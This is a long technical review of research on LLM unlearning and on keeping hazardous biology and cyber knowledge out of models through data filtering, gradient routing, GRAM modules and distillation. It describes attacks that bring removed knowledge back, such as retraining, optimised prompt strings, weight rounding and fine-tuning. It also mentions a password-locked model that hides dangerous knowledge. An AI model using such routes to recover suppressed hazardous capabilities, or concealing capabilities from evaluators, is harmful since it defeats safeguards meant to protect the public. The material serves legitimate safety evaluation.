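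A commenter on the post wondered whether the test is too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were cut out of a model, what remains might let a little retraining restore it. Roger answered that an attacker could take advantage of that too. If what remains makes the knowledge easy to restore, the limit is suppression, whether or not the facts themselves are still stored.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

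*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of unlearning by whether retraining reverses them and whether they are catastrophic, meaning the model also loses what it should keep. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. (A different team wrote the survey of unlearning methods.)

The team worked mainly with Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, and made it forget scientific abstracts and program code. Runs ranged from a single removal request to 100 in a row. The table shows accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. The first three rows show results for gradient ascent with 100 requests, and the last two for WAGLE, which changes only influential weights, with 50 requests.

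| Unlearning | Retraining text | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Forget set | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Moderate | Forget set | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Aggressive | Forget set | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| WAGLE | Part of the retain set | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |
| WAGLE, stronger | Unrelated | 78.9% → 27.8% → 31.5% | 65.5% → 51.4% → 53.5% |

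Xu and colleagues found that a model seemed ruined after both moderate and aggressive unlearning, but retraining repaired it completely after moderate unlearning and hardly at all after aggressive unlearning. Before any retraining, they could see the difference by measuring how far the model's internal states had moved from the original ones. Averaged over the layers, the distance was about 12 after moderate unlearning and 133 after aggressive unlearning. They explain that a small change near the output can ruin the answers but leave the earlier layers intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound and can't easily be reversed.

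The WAGLE results are the closest to what developers want, and the team calls them "seemingly irreversible". But the retraining was much weaker than in the main experiments because it used none of the forget set. In those experiments, retraining on even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and WAGLE might have failed that test too. It also lowered performance on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, which is a large loss for a method in the "non-catastrophic" category.

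### Measuring depth without retraining

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a test that involves no retraining, so it can't reteach the model anything. The test uses a full model that knows the forget set, a reference model trained without it, and the unlearned model. In activation patching, the experimenter gives two models the same question, copies the internal state at one layer from one model into the other, and lets the second model finish.

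They first copy the reference model's state into the full model and measure how much the log probability of the right answer drops. A large drop means that this layer normally carries information which the reference model lacks. Then they do the same with the unlearned model's state. For each layer,

erased share = drop with the unlearned model's state ÷ drop with the reference model's state,

cut off at 0 and 1. The depth score is the average over the layers that carry the knowledge, with more weight on those that carry more of it. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the unlearned model's states are as uninformative as the reference model's.

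One unlearned model was supposed to forget that an invented author wrote historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference model's state lowered the log probability of that answer by 1.299 and the unlearned model's state lowered it by 0.299, so the erased share was 0.23. The score across all layers was 0.21. A simpler technique, which translates each layer's state directly into words, gave 0.80 for the same answer, making the fact look mostly erased. Lee and colleagues think unlearning had shifted the information into a form that direct translation couldn't decode but the full model's later layers could.

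The researchers validated the score on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 without it. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, the best result of the 20 measures they compared. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the groups. They then scored 150 models made with eight unlearning methods. Among the best versions of each method, chosen without regard to depth, only two scored above 0.77.

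| Method | Depth score of its best version |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 |
| AltPO | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.667 |
| NPO | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 |

IdkNLL trains a model to answer "I don't know". In one such model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind, including names and book titles. An average over all questions would have hidden this difference.

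Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a high score can mean either that the knowledge was removed or that the internal state is too scrambled for the full model to use. Scores are cut off at 1, so the two cases look alike. UNDIAL has the highest depth score but came second to last in the team's overall ranking, which also covers forgetting, privacy and general ability. The comparison used only a one-billion-weight Llama model and facts about TOFU's invented authors, the kind of recently taught knowledge that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. The method also needs a reference model to show how close an unlearned model is to complete removal. Without one, it still ranks the models in almost the same order.

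### Asking the model to reconsider

Ordinary users can't retrain a model, but they can question its answer. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, unlearned biology from two open models and gave them a second chance at each WMDP question. In one version they asked the model to reconsider, without indicating whether it had been right. In another they told it when it was wrong and ruled out its first choice. These are the results for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3:

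| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | After ruling out a wrong answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% | 26.8% |
| NPO with a retain set | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% | 55.2% |

A model that guesses gets 25% right on the first try and, with one wrong answer ruled out, a third of the remaining 75% on the second, for a total of 50%. The RMU model's 53.8% is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while the other two models did much better.

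Asking the model to reconsider is a cleaner test because the request contains no information about the answer. The gradient-difference model changed about 25% of its answers and gained 22 points, so at least seven out of eight changes must have corrected a wrong answer. A model without the knowledge couldn't correct its answers that reliably.

The MMLU scores in the last column make this result weaker evidence about capability limits. Gradient difference and NPO had reduced those scores almost to chance. These models had become bad at multiple-choice questions on any subject, and reconsidering may simply have restored some of their general ability to answer them. Only RMU had produced a usable limit, with biology near chance and general knowledge almost intact, and that limit held.

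Pan and Wang interpret RMU's stability as rigidity, since the model often repeated an answer after they told it the answer was wrong. They also found that the model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation that included WMDP biology questions. A user who asked about the restricted subject would then get poor answers on other subjects.

For the other methods, an earlier conversation restored much less of the removed capability than asking the model to reconsider did. With gradient difference, the model's score rose from 26.5% to about 31%, whether the conversation had been about biology or sociology.

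### The objection that tests reteach

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that many of these tests don't justify the conclusions researchers draw from them. Some of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, which has an interest in knowing whether such limits hold.

One group of researchers mainly objects that recovery tests can teach a model the answers. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so can't have known TOFU's invented authors, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, then tested it on others. Its score rose significantly, although learning about one invented author shouldn't help it answer questions about another. The questions must contain patterns that help a model guess, just as the longest answer is often the right one in WMDP's biology questions.

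Prompts can carry information too. One earlier attack put an optimised string of 100 tokens in front of each question and got an unlearned model to answer nearly 55% of WMDP's biology questions. A 100-token string drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. At 2 bits per letter, storing the right letter for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle be a compressed answer key.

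This calculation shows only that the string had enough room to hold the answers. The attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the other 1,290. Feng and colleagues tried to support the idea that a string could carry answers by training a small model on the test answers and using it to create such a string. The string raised the score of an untouched copy from 39.9% to 53.8%. But the untouched model already knew some biology, so the string may have drawn out existing knowledge or led the model to guess in a way that scored better.

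Their complaint about answer formats is better supported. With the same kind of optimised string, a model scored 53.9% when the team compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Retraining also restored NPO models' scores when the team looked at the letters, but not when they looked at the probability of the answer's text. A test that measures only letters can therefore show a recovery that would be of little use to anyone who wanted an explanation. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, while the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

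The test format can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates forgetting. Feng and colleagues therefore want researchers to test in several formats and report how much information their test supplies.

### What a control model adds

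The best answer to the reteaching objection is a control, a model that never had the knowledge and gets exactly the same retraining. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Originally | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| Control, never taught the subject | – | – | 45% |

The drop from 65% to 30% shows that the limited model does worse on the test. It doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

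After this much retraining, the model's score rose from 30% to 60%, so it regained 30 of the 35 points it had lost. Some or all of that gain could come from new learning rather than recovery of the removed capability.

After the same retraining, the limited model scored 60% on the test and the other model scored 45%. If the two are otherwise alike, the 15-point difference means the limit must have suppressed at least part of the knowledge rather than removed it all. The other 15 points of the limited model's improvement are ambiguous, because retraining could have either uncovered the knowledge behind them or taught it.

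If the limited model had also reached 45%, the test would have found no sign of surviving knowledge, at least with this amount of retraining. A score of only 38% would probably have meant that the unlearning method had damaged the model's ability to learn the subject.

The control has to match the limited model in size and general ability, because a weaker model would learn less from the same training and exaggerate the gap. The test also needs enough questions. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 7 points on a 100-question test, but by only about 3 on a 500-question test, where a gap of 15 is convincing.

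Testing after a single amount of retraining also doesn't show how much work the limited model saves an attacker. To measure that, the researcher would keep training the control until it reached 60% too. If this took six times as many examples, the limited model would have saved the attacker five sixths of the work.

Few recovery tests include a real control, meaning a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (the forget set). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining a large modern model this way takes too much computation, so researchers rely on indirect measures. When a control is available, it can be decisive. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports that a retrained model stayed at 50% accuracy on the forget set in a relearning test, while models treated with a wide variety of unlearning methods regained accuracy.

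### Which findings survive

Deeb and Roger's control for the birth years shows that their design can limit how much retraining teaches the model anew. They had no such control for knowledge from pretraining, because every available model had been trained on text about those subjects, so they relied on the facts being independent of one another. Retraining with multiple-choice questions could still have taught the model some ways to guess the answers, particularly on WMDP. Historical dates leave less room for this, because the answer options are all about the same length. The exact figure of 88% is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

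*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* is more open to the objection that retraining teaches the material again, because its main tests retrained the model on the forget set itself. Several retrained models scored higher on that material than the original model, with one NPO version reaching 83.8% compared with the original's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have sharpened the model's knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the models learned the texts during retraining, and they ran no control that would rule this out.

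The objection does not apply to another result from the same experiments. After moderate unlearning, accuracy on the retain set was 6.2%, and retraining on only the forget set brought it back to 65.0%. That retraining could hardly have taught the model the material in the retain set, so the recovery is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed the model's general ability without destroying it. It is weaker evidence that the same was true of the knowledge the team wanted to erase.

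The most damaging result for RMU is also valid. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP biology, then 62.4% after retraining on just five examples from the retain set. The original model had scored 64.4%. Five examples of permitted material can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, and always choosing the longest answer would have raised the score to only about 46%. Feng and colleagues treat the result as a sign of weak unlearning.

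If a capability returns without any training, the test cannot have retaught it. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* reports that rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, a routine way to save memory, can bring back forgotten knowledge. Rounding adds no information about the material the model was meant to forget. The paper's proposed explanation is that unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect other skills, and that rounding can erase such small changes. Activation patching, which also requires no retraining, revealed substantial remaining knowledge after most of the unlearning methods tested.

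The objection is a good reason to distrust exact recovery percentages, especially when a team has retrained a model on the same facts used to test it. But it doesn't overturn the finding that common unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, try to explain why retraining works so well and use the explanation to make unlearning harder to reverse. When a model processes different texts from a forget set, its internal states differ mostly along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and slightly along many minor directions, which depend more on the individual text. The team found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the states along the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of this change but much less of the change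 along minor directions.

Their simplified theory gives the share that retraining reverses along direction k as approximately

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is how much the states vary along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Suppose that cT is 3. For a dominant direction with a variance of 1, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a minor direction with a variance of 0.01, it reverses only 3%.

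Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the forget loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. The team combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of the MLP layers as different as possible from the originals. They also combined it with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method for filtering dominant directions out of the gradients.

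The tests all used Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on some facts and measures its accuracy on others. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and then after retraining.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
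| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

After retraining, the model with the full combination still scored close to chance in biology, and its MMLU score was 64.5%, compared with 65.1% originally. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Without CIR, adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowered the score after retraining by only one to four points. Adding MCU on top of CIR lowered scores by another 3 points in biology, 6 in cybersecurity and 9 on dates. The biology difference could be chance, since Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their own similar tests at up to 5.5 points, but a real effect is more likely because scores fell in all three subjects. The team also found smaller rebounds on two other models, Gemma2-9B and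 Qwen3-8B.

They checked the explanation by ignoring other directions instead of the dominant ones. In cybersecurity, the model reached 31.6% after retraining when the dominant directions were ignored, 36.9% when directions of medium importance were ignored, and 37.6% when random ones were, which supports the idea that the choice of direction matters. The number of directions also matters, at least in biology, where ignoring only two left the model at 36.7% after retraining, while ignoring between four and 32 kept it at about 24 to 26%.

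Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether jailbreaks or rounding the weights would bring the knowledge back. Earlier methods show why a wider range of tests matters. RepNoise, also meant to withstand fine-tuning, failed when Deeb and Roger searched more thoroughly for training settings that would defeat it. They also note that TAR is vulnerable to fine-tuning with small adapters. Pal found that a method's resistance to retraining on the forbidden subject can differ substantially from its resistance to fine-tuning on something else, so a method needs to pass both tests.

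Methods designed to block retraining also make the relearning test less reliable, because the test relies on retraining to reveal hidden knowledge. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes an extreme case, a model that withholds dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. If its developer had also made it resist fine-tuning, the test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone, while anyone with the password could still use it. For these methods, a low score after retraining needs support from a test that doesn't rely on retraining, such as activation patching.

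## Excluding or isolating a capability during training

Retraining a model or rounding its weights can bring back knowledge that unlearning only hid. Some researchers therefore intervene before or during pretraining, so that the model never learns the knowledge and there is nothing to bring back. The simplest method is data filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues tested on the biology covered by WMDP.

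### Taking the texts out

The filter has two stages. A large language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The first stage keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and removes only those it classifies as hazardous, so a leaflet about not spreading germs can stay. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

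The team compared three models with 6.9 billion weights each. One trained on all the data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document with at least two listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final training stage. The "weak filter" model used the same filtered pretraining text, but the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, so the team removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. All three models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice.

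The team trained the unfiltered model until it got about 50% of WMDP's biology questions right. They tested the filtered models with the four answer options in the prompt, and again without them, by comparing the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. Without the options, the filtered models scored at chance. With the options, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than an unfiltered model treated with circuit breakers, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on a forbidden subject. Outside biology, the filtered models did no worse overall on MMLU or on three tests of common sense and text completion.

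### Teaching the subject back

Filtering withstood retraining better than circuit breakers did. The team fine-tuned the models on two passes through WMDP's forget set, a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. This set is useful to an attacker because it contains the same kind of papers that the exam questions came from. The filtered models still scored below the original unfiltered model at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

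O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP biology score stays below the baseline after such an attack, and they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good material. Stephen Casper, a co-author, went further in a University of Oxford press release, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments don't support such an absolute claim. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect suitable training material to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP, a proxy for truly hazardous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the real material may be harder to collect.

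*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of withholding data on viruses from models trained on proteins. In a model with three billion weights, filtering lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements for viral proteins by 0.116. After the model was trained on the withheld data, there was no measurable gap. The protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to teach the model the missing subject.

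O'Brien and colleagues published their models and invited others to look for weaknesses. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the usual reading of their retraining results. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers, but one set may be easier to fine-tune than another. In short retraining runs of 293 updates, the strongly filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training material, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling some of the filtered model's weights before retraining, in a way that left its answers unchanged, raised its result to 69.3%. Rescaling adds no knowledge of biology, so the speed of relearning in these runs depended on more than missing information. The paper limits this conclusion to these runs, and it doesn't overturn the much longer test.

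Other work has tried to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens on medical subjects instead of whole documents. This reduced medical skill as much as removing whole documents did, and it harmed other skills less. They estimate that, for their largest models, filtering made learning medicine take about 7,000 times as much computation. The effect grew with model size over a roughly hundredfold range.

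*DETER* adds suppression to filtering. While pretraining a model on filtered text, the developer repeatedly applies gradient ascent to medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained only on filtered text. This resistance to retraining is useful against an attacker, but a developer would want to know whether customers can still teach the model neighbouring subjects.

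### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore use any hazardous paper it finds.

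Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from answering even when the prompt contained the necessary passage. But an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage got past every combination of defenses tested.

The experiments also leave out much of a commercial model's training. The models handled only text and had no instruction training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

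### Reserving part of the network

Filtering keeps a subject out of the model for every user, so a developer who also wants a version for virologists has to train a second model. Gradient routing produces both versions from one training run by steering what the model learns about the subject into weights that the developer can delete later.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of every layer. In their larger experiment this was 64 of the 4,096 units in each MLP layer and one of 32 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. They call the reserved weights θ_forget and all the others θ_retain. Training then depends on the label of each text:

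- A text on the chosen subject goes through the whole network. The developer computes the gradient for every weight but sets it to zero for θ_retain, so only θ_forget changes.
- A text that is clearly about something else goes through with θ_forget set to zero. Only θ_retain changes, and it learns to work without the reserved part.
- A text with no clear label trains all the weights in the ordinary way.

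After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently, and the knowledge stored there is gone.

The method also works on much of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, meaning that less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same fifth would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights.

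They then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to delete biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles. The penalty for each model is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same level, so a penalty of 99% means that the unfiltered model would need only 1% of its full training. The last column gives the amount of biology text that brought each model back to the unfiltered model's level.

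| Method | Penalty in biology | Penalty in medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty in general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| RMU, applied after training | – | – | – | 13 million |

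The negative penalties arise because, in the filtered models, training time that would have gone to biology went to other subjects. Gradient routing slowed general learning by only 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures), but it considerably damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences.

The routed model resisted relearning about as well as filtered models did, and far better than a model treated with RMU. To check that it wasn't simply worse at learning, the team compared it with filtered models stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, it relearned biology about as slowly as the model trained without biology articles. It relearned faster than that model in the first steps, so some of its biology knowledge had probably only been suppressed.

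The full model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, which makes it a weak assistant for the virologists who are supposed to use it. A looser version, in which biology text could also change some shared weights, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after.

Routing seems to work best from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to add removable parts to a model that had already learned the subject. With only Shilov and colleagues' masking rule, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after those parts were deleted, because the rule keeps new knowledge out of the old weights but doesn't move the knowledge already there. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports applying routing to finished models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviours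 rather than knowledge.

### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues, from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds four small modules to each layer, next to its main MLP. The modules are for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. If x is the input to the layer, the output is

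E_core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x),

where each E is a module's output and each m is 1 if the developer leaves that module on and 0 if not. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations of a single model. The published measurements mostly cover the five with at most one module on, along with the one that has all four on.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account of the training, in which the model uses its general knowledge to make predictions about virology text, but only the virology module learns from it. In the main experiment, every batch of virology text updated the virology module, but half the time it also updated the general weights. Updating the general weights more often makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves it with more virology knowledge when the module is off. When the model read ordinary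 text, the team switched on a random module one time in five so that the general weights would learn to work with or without a module switched on.

Roland and colleagues score models by a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same result. In a small trial on children's stories, topics that stayed on scored 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. A deleted topic, stories about deadlines, scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The main model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. It also scored close to filtering on general text, on subjects that stayed on and on deleted ones. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five.

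When the team fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens, the deleted subjects also returned about as slowly as in the filtered models. The same fine-tuning undid most of the effect of an ordinary unlearning method.

The team also trained a model on general text alone, froze it and trained one adapter for each subject. This simpler approach matched GRAM when only one adapter was in use. With all four on at once, the adapters interfered with each other and the model got worse at everything, whereas GRAM's modules worked together without loss. Roland and colleagues say they can't yet explain the difference.

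The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. With both methods, performance on the deleted subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased. They suggest that a small model improves on any text mostly by learning how language works in general, while a large one gains more from learning the subject itself, which a filtered or routed model can't do.

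This trend is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker for the largest models. At 2 and 5 billion weights, the team trained each model only once and measured only the configuration with virology on. At the largest size, the virology result was so much better than expected that they marked their own guess at the correct value on the chart. They also used the same half a million tokens for the relearning test at every size. Those tokens are a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data, so part of the growing resistance to relearning may come from a relatively weaker attack.

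All of GRAM's results measure how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it does on exams such as WMDP or on practical tasks. Nobody has tested the method at the scale of a leading commercial model, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction training would blur the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

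### Training a new model on a suppressed one

Filtering and routing require a developer to plan the limit before pretraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a finished model and uses distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to make the same predictions as an existing one, the teacher.

In their first experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second one of the same design on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until almost no difference was left. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions. The bilingual model and the third model behaved almost identically before they were retrained on Korean. The bilingual model then relearned Korean much faster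 than the English-only model learned it, while the third model learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, so the team used models that had been through unlearning as teachers. Such a teacher may still have plenty of Korean in its weights, but its predictions on Korean text are nearly useless, and the student is trained only on those predictions. The students relearned the unwanted material far more slowly than their teachers, and some took about as long as a model trained on filtered data. The same was true in arithmetic, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

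The result depends on how well the capability was suppressed in the teacher. In arithmetic, a teacher trained with RMU solved 62% of the permitted problems and 6.8% of the forbidden ones. A teacher trained to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forbidden problems solved 80% and 1.3%, and its student was harder to retrain.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model only partly and then repair it by distillation. They call the method UNDO. If θ stands for the unlearned weights and N for a set of random numbers, the student starts from

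(1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here β sets the size of the random numbers and α sets the amount of damage. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. The team then trained the student until it recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the permitted material or had gone through the whole pretraining text once. More damage made the forbidden skill harder to relearn, but repairing the student took longer.

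At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But the original model has to be trained first, which brings the total to 1.6 to 1.8 training runs. A developer who can label the text can filter it from the start and train only once. UNDO makes the most sense for companies that already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, because applying unlearning first adds little computation.

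The benefit was smaller on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights, at α = 0.25. Relearning slowed in both biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar tradeoff between robustness and general skill. The team attributes the smaller benefit to the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it with a longer repair.

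### When the labels are wrong

Filtering, routing and distillation all keep the forbidden subject from influencing the weights the developer releases. They differ in how much they rely on identifying that subject in the training text.

A model still learns from every document the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues worry that this problem gets worse as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning in which roughly the same number of malicious documents was enough to influence models of any size, so a larger model would need a more accurate filter. Rathi and Radford, however, conclude that filtering can tolerate noisy labels given enough pretraining. The two findings are compatible because attackers write poisoned documents to have as much effect as possible, while the documents a filter misses are usually ordinary.

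Filtering out more hazardous documents also removes more harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Routing works better than filtering or adapters when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data and let the unlabelled half update the whole network. The average compute ratio for the deleted subjects was then 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. However, a ratio of 0.60 means that the model without the module still performs as well on the deleted subject as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, so it has kept a good deal of the subject.

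Distillation needs labels only for the unlearning step. Its weak point is any subject that the forget set doesn't cover, because the teacher would still make good predictions about that subject and the student would learn them.

### Facts and broad skills

Filtering training data has worked much less well against harmful behaviour than against hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. Those models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could also bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well here because being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no exact knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is exact and appears in a small share of documents, so a model not trained on them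 can't produce it.

Reasoning poses the same problem in a stronger form. A model can learn it from proofs, court judgments, computer programs and arguments in online forums, and a filter that removed all of these would leave little worth training on. GRAM's deadline stories are a milder case. The model could still predict them fairly well after the deletion, presumably because most of what it takes to follow them also appears in other stories. Skills with clear boundaries are easier to exclude. Korean has its own script and multiplication problems are easy to recognise, which helps explain why experiments on languages and arithmetic go well.

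A model that can still reason may be able to compensate for missing facts. In a simple case, the filtered biology models answered questions using an abstract in the prompt. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a post on LessWrong, raises the harder case of a model that keeps learning after its release and works out the missing knowledge itself. The experiments on filtering, routing and distillation used models far too small to test this.

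## Checking whether a paper's terms match its results

Several papers on limiting capabilities use stronger words than their experiments support. For example, Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their user profiles remove knowledge, even though the profiles are reversible. A sceptic might say that the field's optimism rests on jargon. That criticism applies most to the word "unlearning", which researchers use for at least six different aims.

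### What the word originally promised

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "unlearning" to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget particular data quickly and completely. Most early work responded to privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted. Deleting someone's records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Training a new model without the records solves the problem but is very expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to get the same result.

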